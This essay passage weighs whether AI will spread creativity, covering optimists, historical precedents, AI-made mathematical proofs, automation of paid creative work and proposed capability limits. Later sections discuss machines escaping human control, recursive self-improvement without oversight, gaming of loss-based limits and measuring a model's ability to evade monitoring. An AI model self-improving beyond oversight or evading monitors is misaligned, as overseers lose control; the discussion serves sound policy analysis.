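Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, is more interested in ordinary users. In *Superagency* (2025), he and the writer Greg Beato use the title word for what happens when so many people gain new abilities from AI that the effects compound through society. They argue that even people who rarely use AI will benefit. Hoffman likes to compare this with the car, which gives its driver more freedom and also lets a doctor reach a patient who cannot drive. The comparison works less well for creativity than for welfare, because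 people can enjoy their neighbours' AI-assisted songs without becoming songwriters themselves.

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation to run competitions for inventors, makes the broadest argument. In *Abundance* (2012), he and the journalist Steven Kotler argue that technology makes scarce things plentiful. Their opening example is aluminium, which was a luxury in the mid-nineteenth century and became cheap after chemists learned to extract it with electricity. They expected the internet to widen participation in a similar way, as billions of newly connected people contributed ideas that the rest of the world had never been able to hear. Diamandis co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil and shares his faith in exponential trends.

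All four men believe that good ideas are more common than the means to carry them out, but their hopes require different amounts of AI progress. Hoffman's argument would work with today's systems and a few decades of steady adoption. Diamandis needs prices to keep falling, which could happen without any machine redesigning itself. Hassabis needs AI that can do much more science than it does now, though apparently not runaway self-improvement. In the a16z interview, Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, recalled Hassabis telling him that Google DeepMind had stepped back from recursive self-improvement because its existing methods already produced so much of value. Only Altman's promise of abundant ideas and means comes close to needing a singularity, and his simpler claim about software and art does not.

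### What the speakers stand to gain

These men all have a financial or career stake in AI. Altman runs OpenAI. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reports that, around the time of DevDay, the company was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Hassabis runs Google's main AI laboratory. Hoffman backed OpenAI early and has co-founded AI companies, and Diamandis invests in technology start-ups.

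The hopeful message also meets a public relations need. In Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*, Altman says the industry has done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits, including creativity and entrepreneurship. The article links this failure to a growing backlash.

The argument can be right even though the speakers have an interest in it, and anyone can check whether AI cuts the cost of a short film from thousands of pounds to tens. Their interest is a better reason to discount their anecdotes, because the head of OpenAI will hear more about users who were delighted with ChatGPT, like the 85-year-old, than about those who stopped using it. It is also a reason to give extra weight to what they say against their own interest, such as Altman's admission about inertia and Hassabis's warning about slop.

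### Whether the Renaissance is a good model

Christopher Koopman (2026), head of the Abundance Institute think tank, replied to the UN speech with *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*. He argues that Altman has the history backwards because the Renaissance produced treasures but did very little for most people. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. Princes and popes paid for the art, decided what artists would make, and used the work to decorate their own palaces and churches.

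Koopman credits the Industrial Revolution with the real progress. Around 1800, about one English child in three died before age five, compared with about one in 200 today. He thinks the revolution also spread power and the freedom to innovate. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines at a prince's court, and four centuries later two bicycle mechanics from Ohio, Wilbur and Orville Wright, built one that flew. Koopman fears that the international standards Altman called for would bring patronage back by entrenching companies like OpenAI and giving officials new power.

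His wage figure matches what economic historians have found for England. But they mostly attribute the fall to population growth and rising food prices, so it is weak evidence about the effects of art or patronage. His account of the Industrial Revolution also leaves out the hardship of its early decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen reports that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Altman's phrase "upheaval and disarray" fairly describes what many workers went through for roughly two generations, and most of the gains Koopman celebrates came later.

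Koopman and Altman also measure different things. Shoes and child mortality matter more than frescoes to most people, but they cannot show whether a population became more creative. Koopman's best cultural example has the same problem, because it shows people gaining access to art as an audience. In 1857 a London museum put a full-size cast of Michelangelo's *David* on display, and it soon installed gas lighting so that working people could visit after their shifts. The Renaissance, Altman's example, is also a weak precedent for creativity across a whole population, since a few thousand artists and scholars did most of the work that made it famous and most people could not read.

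The Wright brothers are a stronger example, and they support the Renaissance case as much as Koopman's. They had no patron and paid for their experiments with the profits of a bicycle shop. Leonardo had genius and rich employers but lacked a light engine and a usable theory of lift. Once other people had supplied cheap parts and published what they knew, two mechanics could carry out an idea that he could not. AI could put many more people in the Wrights' position where the work is design, calculation or code. It will help less where an inventor still has to pay for materials and wrecked prototypes.

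Patronage is the part of Koopman's argument that Altman most needs to answer. Someone who makes a film with AI doesn't need a prince's approval, but she does need a company to keep offering the tool. According to the August interview, OpenAI has given up Sora, its video generator, to concentrate scarce computing power and staff on general intelligence, scientific discovery and infrastructure. That may be a sensible business decision, but it means that anyone who had come to rely on Sora in their work depended on OpenAI's priorities. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in established companies and should support developers of both open and closed models. Open models, which people can download and keep, would protect users better than any assurance from a company.

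### What printing did, and what it left undone

The printing press is a closer precedent for AI than Renaissance painting because it was a cheap tool that spread across a continent. Palmer treats AI as the latest step in an information revolution that has lasted twenty generations. Printers were making bulky Gutenberg Bibles in 1450 and slim pocket books forty years later. Twenty years after that, networks of pamphleteers were using the press. People who remembered when a scribe took six months to copy a book lived to see Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses in print in London seventeen days after he released them in Wittenberg.

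The number of books grew enormously. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate that western Europe produced about 5 million manuscript books in the whole fifteenth century. Its printers produced more than 12 million books between 1454 and 1500, and more than 200 million in the sixteenth century. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar finds that book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 percentage points more over the next century than similar cities without one. Some of that growth must have come from people moving in, but it still suggests that the Renaissance economy was more dynamic than Koopman allows.

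The range of books widened more slowly. Early printers preferred titles with proven demand, such as prayer books, grammars and the classics, and about seven in ten surviving editions from before 1501 are in Latin. Pamphlets, news and popular works in everyday languages multiplied in the following century. If AI follows a similar pattern, the large volume of early work will be a poor guide to what people eventually make.

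Palmer concludes that giving more people the power of expression "always aids the democratization of power". "Always" is too strong, since presses also printed manuals for witch-hunters and propaganda for religious wars, and Palmer herself calls many moments of the print revolution terrifying. She grants that AI threatens the livelihoods of today's app makers, as earlier tools threatened those of scribes, typists and photographers. But she argues that artists were already struggling because copyright mostly serves large companies, and she compares AI to an elixir poured into a leaking cup. She thinks whether the change goes well depends on policies such as safety nets and copyright reform. She published the essay in an anthology on Microsoft's website and was not paid for it.

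The printing press made copies of a book cheap but left the author with as much writing to do as before. Generative AI reduces the work of creating the original, and the internet has already made copies nearly free. AI could therefore turn a much larger share of people into creators than printing did. Denis Pelli and Charles Bigelow estimated in *A Writing Revolution* (2009) that the number of people publishing a book each year had grown nearly tenfold per century since 1400. By 2000 it had reached about a million, which was still only around 0.01 per cent of the world's population.

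Money cannot explain why that figure stayed so low, because pencils and paper have been cheap for more than a century. Most people who feel they have a novel in them never write it because they lack the time, practice or patience. Films are different, because a student can make hundreds of real choices about a scene and lack only the actors and cameras. A tool that supplies these leaves most of her choices in place. With a novel, choosing the sentences is most of the creative work. AI can save a would-be novelist years of practice only by writing many of the sentences for her, and the more it writes, the harder it is to say that she wrote the book.

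## The case that machines, not people, would do the creating

A novelist who lets AI write most of her sentences may still have chosen the story and decided which drafts to keep. If machines were also better than she is at inventing stories and judging drafts, she would have little left to add. Some writers expect a singularity to put everyone, including scientists, in that position. Kurzweil and Altman could then be right that much more new work is coming, but wrong to expect people to create it.

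### The last invention

The argument starts from Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make. Good (1962) had already pictured "giant strides every month" on problems in medicine, while human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

Good welcomed the prospect, and wrote in the 1965 paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His famous line also requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people tend to drop when they quote it. Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the line in 1993, but he doubted that it would hold. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Unlike in Good's account, scientists might therefore not benefit from the machine's cures.

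Good wrote only that people would not *need* to invent. People kept running after they had cars, and they might keep inventing too. They would stop adding anything to science or art only if machines were better at every kind of creative work, including deciding what to make. The machines would also have to be cheap and plentiful enough to produce anything a person might have made, and to produce it sooner.

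Suppose the mathematicians in some field settle ten open problems a year. Then AI systems arrive that settle a thousand a year, including the ten that people would have reached. The mathematicians are as clever as before and may work as hard, but they now add nothing to what is known. In Boden's terms, they are still psychologically creative, because their ideas are new to them, but no longer historically creative.

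The argument that machines would replace human creators is strongest for discovery, where a machine could reach a result before people do. A theorem, for example, needs to be proved only once. The argument is weaker for songs, because one good song about grief leaves room for others. Machines would crowd out songwriters mainly by taking up listeners' time.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have already seen some of this. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human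 mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before.

A month later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 over decades, and many expected the true limit to be 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the result, that 2.25 is achievable and nothing lower is. For tables with a thousand rows, ignoring constant factors, that means about 5.6 million steps instead of a billion. Simonton counts surprise as part of creativity, and this result is surprising because it contradicts what many experts believed.

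The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the interesting points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. It implies that the number of primes below any given size stays very close to a known estimate. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code, and volunteers verified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

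Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) outlines. Mathematicians proved a similar statement long ago about curves in a simpler number system. One method, Stepanov's, uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Vanishing many times has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating this with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another.

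If a graduate student had thought of Claude's idea, nobody would hesitate to call the student creative. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems because solving them seems to require a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. Tao had also speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof, so it is too early to know how useful Claude's idea will be elsewhere.

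People still played a part, but how much they contributed varied widely. Alpöge's timeline for the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. It is hard to call someone who types one prompt a co-discoverer.

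People also posed all three problems, and a good question can be as creative as its answer. But Claude has gone slightly beyond its instructions. In August it attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but produced a different result about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that this result had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. The magazine also published *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, but that headline was out of date after about three months.

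### Paid creative work

Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check whether an AI system's proof is right. Williams suggests that the skill may not carry over, leaving models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the podcast. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 paid projects that freelancers had already finished, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design, animation and audio production. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

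In October 2025 the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Many failures were basic, such as files that would not open, videos that stopped far too early, and a house that looked different from one view to the next. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Two other leading models scored about 21 per cent.

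A rise from six projects to 99 in thirteen months is very fast. But the index measures whether work is good enough to sell, and a client who orders a 3D model of a kettle does not particularly want an original design, so the evaluators would pass a competent, unimaginative one. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and in every project a person had already decided what to commission. The index is therefore good evidence that AI can carry out professional creative work, but weaker evidence that AI could decide what is worth making.

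In the Renaissance case, AI's role is to carry out people's ideas. If an agent animates a short film as well as a professional, Palmer's student gains a film she could never have paid for, and an animator may lose a $200 job. The same score therefore supports both the hope and the fear. Which matters more depends on how many people are in the student's position and on what the animator does next.

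### What effort would be for

Suppose the trend continues until machines are better at everything, but they stay safe and everyone shares in the wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers of AI widely known, considers this happier case in *Deep Utopia* (2024) and asks what people in such a "solved world" would have left to do.

Bostrom distinguishes between shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but fill their days much as rich retired people do now, with sport, study, gardens and grandchildren. Deep redundancy extends to those activities too, because people do many of them partly for a result. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and an AI could choose a sofa that a person who enjoys shopping for one would like better than her own choice. Learning and even some of parenting might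 have shortcuts too.

Creative hobbies are vulnerable in the same way. A man who spends five years learning the guitar so that he can play at his daughter's wedding could have better music at once, and in Bostrom's most extreme scenario he could have the skill installed in his brain. He could still learn by practising, but he would know that he had no practical reason to.

Bostrom does not conclude that life would be empty, because pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for themselves would remain. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only a club. He borrows this idea from Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits imagined a utopia where anyone can get the answer to a scientific question from a computer,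 but some people work it out themselves, as others do a crossword without looking at the solution.

Creating for its own sake is the hardest part of human creativity for machines to take away. People can do it without being the best, or even good, and a billion of them can do it at once. However, a mathematician who proves a known theorem again for fun gives up the chance to be first, and nobody else gains from her effort. If everyone lived this way, people might be more creative on average than they are now, since they would have more time, but civilisation would not get any more good new work from them. AI would also deserve only part of the credit for this creativity, because people have always been able to sing for pleasure.

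### What other people might still want

Some human work might keep its value because a person made it. Chess engines have been clearly stronger than the best players since the mid-2000s, yet people still pay to watch the players. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar found that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they said they could not tell it apart from human work. Bostrom makes a related point about personal ties. If a daughter wants her father to play the guitar at her wedding, no machine can do it for him, so the five years he spent on the instrument still serve a purpose.

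This preserves an audience for human work and, for some people, an income. It applies well to performance, craft, gifts and memoirs but poorly to discovery, because a patient wants the drug that works and does not care who designed it. It also depends on buyers being able to tell what a person made, and on a taste that children who grow up with AI music might not share. Few people attract an audience of strangers. Millions play chess, but only a few hundred make a good living from being watched.

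Economists point to comparative advantage as a different reason to expect that people will keep a role. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can design 100 logos or write 10 songs, while a person can design one logo or write one song. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to write a song, it could design ten logos, while the person could design only one. If the person writes a song, the AI can write one fewer and use the six minutes to design ten more logos. The world is better off than if the person had designed a logo or done nothing.

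The economics writer Noah Smith applies this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that computing power will stay scarce enough to be reserved for more valuable uses, leaving well-paid work for people. OpenAI's decision to drop the video generator Sora is a small example of computing power going to other uses instead of creative work.

As long as AI is scarce, comparative advantage can guarantee that a songwriter's hour adds something, but not that she can live on what she earns. In the example, nobody would pay her more for a song than the cost of six minutes of the AI's time. That is 50 cents if the AI costs $5 an hour, and 5 cents if the price then falls tenfold. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), where wages in a fully automated economy come to depend on the cost of the computing that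 could replace the worker. The songwriter also adds something only because the AI is busy with other work, which falls far short of the amplified creativity that Kurzweil promised.

### A culture that no longer depends on people

All of these replies assume that people would still shape the culture around them, if only by what they enjoy and pay for. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) question this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need people to write, sing and share them. As AI takes over these tasks, these systems need people less, which removes much of the pressure to serve them.

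Competition could shift creative work from people to machines without anyone planning it or any machine rebelling. A publisher that uses AI to write and market books will undercut one that doesn't, so each publisher has a reason to switch even if all of them regret the result.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on an analogy with evolution. Stories, fashions and beliefs spread when people copy them, and those that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and summarise stories and discuss them with one another, stories can spread for reasons that have little to do with whether they are good for people. Human tastes might change as well. Someone whose closest companion is an AI, and who has heard mostly machine-made music since childhood, may sincerely prefer that music. Her choices would still count in the market, but AI would have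 done much to shape them.

The argument is conceptual, and the evidence so far supports only its first half. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures for books show that machines have moved into production, but the readers were still people spending their own money. As long as people are the ones buying, both human and machine authors have to please them. The warning signs would be AI agents choosing what people read, or AI systems becoming a large audience themselves.

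If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the strongest remaining reply is that people can create for the sake of creating, since a person can write poems in any culture that leaves her food and free time. The reply that people prefer human work is weaker, because the culture could change that preference.

### Why some optimists now want limits

Several people building these systems share part of this worry. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a post that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", a line TechRadar used as the title of its article. They called such a future "unfulfilling" as well as "dangerous", according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*.

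On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

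Their reasoning departs from Good's condition about docility. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that even with perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match people's, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, people could lose control of what even an entirely docile machine was doing.

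Altman explained his change of mind in the a16z interview. He calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", and *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he reached the conclusion with regret. He said his confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, the process that Good thought would leave human intelligence far behind) without anything going wrong was "not super-high". Altman does not expect the limit to last for ever, Sanders reports, "because I think people will get smarter".

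That last remark puts Altman close to Kurzweil's view. If people could improve themselves, through implants or otherwise, a limit set relative to human ability would hold the machines back while people caught up, and human work could keep advancing the frontier. Without such improvement, the limit would have to stay low permanently.

Even a strict limit would do less for human creativity than it might seem. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do. Today's models already prove theorems faster than any mathematician, and a model could do that and still be easy to monitor. To put mathematicians back at the frontier, companies would have to withdraw systems they already have, and nobody at OpenAI has suggested that.

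There is also the problem of what to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and the perplexity follows from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where models began to solve open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Because such a small change separates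 an early chatbot from a model that can solve open mathematical problems, companies would have to set any limit very precisely.

The companies could not simply share a number, because each tests on its own code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed this out when he replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he objected to relying on loss.

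His main complaint is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's own scale of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, but a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first because its loss is lower. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives most of his figures in Chinese.

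Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no drawback by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Kaplan's point that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

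Kaplan works for a competitor, but his figures are about OpenAI's models, and an estimate from outside both companies supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how quickly models that anyone can download improved when perplexity stayed the same. They improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies, especially once a limit gave them a reason to focus entirely on reinforcement learning. If it did, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, so systems that would otherwise have arrived in four years would arrive in less than eight.

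## The sceptics' case against the singularity and against AI as a source of creativity

Altman and Kaplan disagree about how to slow AI down, but both take seriously the possibility that it will far surpass people. Some sceptics doubt that this will happen, while others doubt that people create much when they use AI, however capable it becomes.

Doubts about the singularity and doubts about AI as a source of creativity don't have to go together. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues against a singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), but he expects machines to surpass human intelligence, and he leaves aside the old objection that machines cannot be creative. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also doubts that a singularity is near, yet he says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that AI makes him feel as if he has superpowers. Someone who expects Good's intelligence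 explosion soon could still agree with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) that people who type a prompt make too few choices to count as artists.

### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh defines a singularity as an intelligence explosion with exponential growth. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth. He also pointed out that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 rises in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has settled which scale suits intelligence.

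Walsh begins with speed. Computers run much faster than neurons, but he adapts an example of Vinge's to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years to train might learn a decent game. That is hard to believe, because a dog presumably has no chance of succeeding at any attempt, so more attempts would not help it. Speed does help a system that sometimes finds the right answer and can tell when it has, just as making ten mock-ups helps a director who can recognise the one that works. An AI might also think better, not just faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that it might have more powerful mental representations than people do.

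Walsh next asks why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they were less special than they had thought, and intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroaches to mice to people. Yampolskiy answers that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that a universal computer can. But so could a programmable pocket calculator with enough memory, so this does not single out the human level. A more sensible threshold is the ability to do AI research, which lies near human ability because people do that research now. Walsh objects, correctly, that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can continue that research without them.

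He puts more weight on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at learning. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had made computers much better at recognising speech but had not helped them design better learning algorithms. People still did that, with great effort. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest objection. He replies that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people at AI research too, but this does not explain how an AI would reach that level. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set a harder test for *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes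 it. Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents showed limits in creativity and judgement, though Narayanan thinks they might overcome these soon. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour the approach they took.

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is the easiest to put into numbers. Early improvements to an AI system are often easy and later ones hard. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1, its first redesign adds a half, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. It can redesign itself for ever without getting past 2:

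1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Yampolskiy points out that shrinking improvements can also add up without limit, as they do in the harmonic series:

1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … = ∞

This series grows slowly. The machine would need 12,366 redesigns to become ten times as intelligent as it was at the start. That would take about a thousand years at one redesign a month, or about seventeen months at one an hour.

Intelligence could increase greatly even if successive redesigns bring it towards a ceiling. If the first redesign adds a tenth of the starting level and each later one adds 99 per cent as much as the one before, returns diminish from the beginning, but intelligence still approaches 11 times its starting level. The outcome depends on how quickly the returns fall and how long each redesign takes, and Walsh measures neither. He does cite Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who thought that research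 on the mind would slow because each advance demands more specialised knowledge. Economists have built models of such bottlenecks.

Walsh's last two arguments concern limits. Physics limits every machine, and intelligence may have limits of its own, much as people seem unable to maintain more than about 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees little reason to assume these limits lie far beyond us, while Yampolskiy thinks they may be too distant to matter.

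Sceptics also draw on computing theory, which shows that some problems grow too fast for better hardware to keep up. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 possible routes through 20 towns. If one computer can check them all, a computer a million times faster could check all the routes through only 24 towns in the same time. But mathematicians have found the shortest tour of more than 80,000 points by using methods that don't check every route, and Walsh grants that much of AI consists of such short cuts. No program can solve some other problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but a machine with that limit could still outdo people at everything else.

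Yampolskiy had made almost the same six arguments a year before Walsh, and he still leans towards expecting a singularity. The arguments give good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, but without numbers they cannot show that it is unlikely.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how slowly societies change. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people in control, and reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

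On their account, AI changes the economy in stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, and some people start to use them. Organisations then rebuild themselves around the new tool, which is the last and slowest stage. In his keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan illustrated this with factories. Owners first tried to replace their steam engines with electric power, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, in which owners sent power wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around an assembly line.

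Narayanan thinks that software is following this pattern. In a September 2026 note, he writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. By his estimate, coding was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, a team could work at most one and a half times as fast, because it would still have to find out what customers need and then test, maintain and take responsibility for the product.

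Agents' unreliability slows their adoption further. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks may succeed on the same ones every time, so a company can safely hand those over. But if it fails 30 per cent of the time on any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan adds that unpredictability can be useful to a writer who wants an agent to explore different possibilities.

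He does not expect recursive self-improvement to remove these delays. A new treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients, no matter how capable its designer is. In the September note, he predicts that people will remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that someone can specify, because work also includes the steps between tasks. He welcomes this because those steps let people oversee the process. He would rather regulate AI systems that improve themselves in a fully closed loop than limit computing power.

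The case is strong for hospitals, courts and factories. It is weaker for AI research, because AI companies can use their own tools immediately, and for mathematics, where a result can be accepted as soon as a computer has checked the proof. AI can also help a firm rewrite its software and retrain its staff, whereas electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory, so electricity's forty years may be a poor guide to how long adaptation will take this time. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) goes further and suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

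### Art as a great many choices

Chiang's argument about art does not depend on how fast AI improves. He says art results from making many choices. By his rough count, a 10,000-word story contains about 10,000 choices, one for each word, and a 100-word prompt contains about 100. The program has to make the other 99 per cent of the choices. It can average what other writers have chosen, which produces bland work, or imitate one writer, which produces derivative work.

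Chiang's argument directly challenges the Renaissance case, which treats having an idea and carrying it out as separate jobs. He thinks AI companies are in effect promising art that is all inspiration and no perspiration. He doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced each sentence with another that meant the same. Many novelists have met someone who offers them a great idea for a novel in return for half the proceeds. Chiang argues that turning such an idea into a novel takes much more than typing it out.

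The number of choices a maker makes cannot be a sufficient test, since a haiku has fewer words than many prompts. Chiang could answer that the poet chose every word of the haiku, so what matters is how much of the finished work its maker decided. But photography is a problem for that standard, because a photographer does not place each leaf on a tree.

Chiang suspects that people did not at first see photography as an art because it seemed to involve few choices. Over time they discovered many, and the difference between an amateur's pictures and a professional's is easy to see. He doubts that a text prompt offers similar room for choice. Film also changed where the choices are made. A director may never touch the camera or sew a costume, and does much of the job by telling other people what she wants and choosing among what they offer.

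But the leaves in the photograph come from a scene the photographer found, and the costume comes from a designer who made her own choices. An image generator instead supplies details from patterns in other people's pictures, so someone who admires the folds of a sleeve may be admiring something nobody chose for this picture.

A better reply to Chiang is that people can spend long sessions revising what they make with AI, and he accepts much of this argument. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, to get 20 for an exhibition. Chiang says a person with very fine control over such a program could deserve to be called an artist.

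How much control a person has depends on when she does the choosing. To pick one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits of information. Suppose an artist generates 5,000 finished pictures and keeps one:

log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12 bits

A poet supplies as much by choosing one word from a vocabulary of 5,000. Now suppose that the artist generates ten versions, keeps the best, asks for ten variations on it, and does this 1,000 times:

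1,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3,300 bits

The number of bits doesn't measure whether the choices were good. But an artist who guides a picture through a thousand rounds of changes contributes far more to it than one who chooses among finished pictures, and Miller did revise his images repeatedly.

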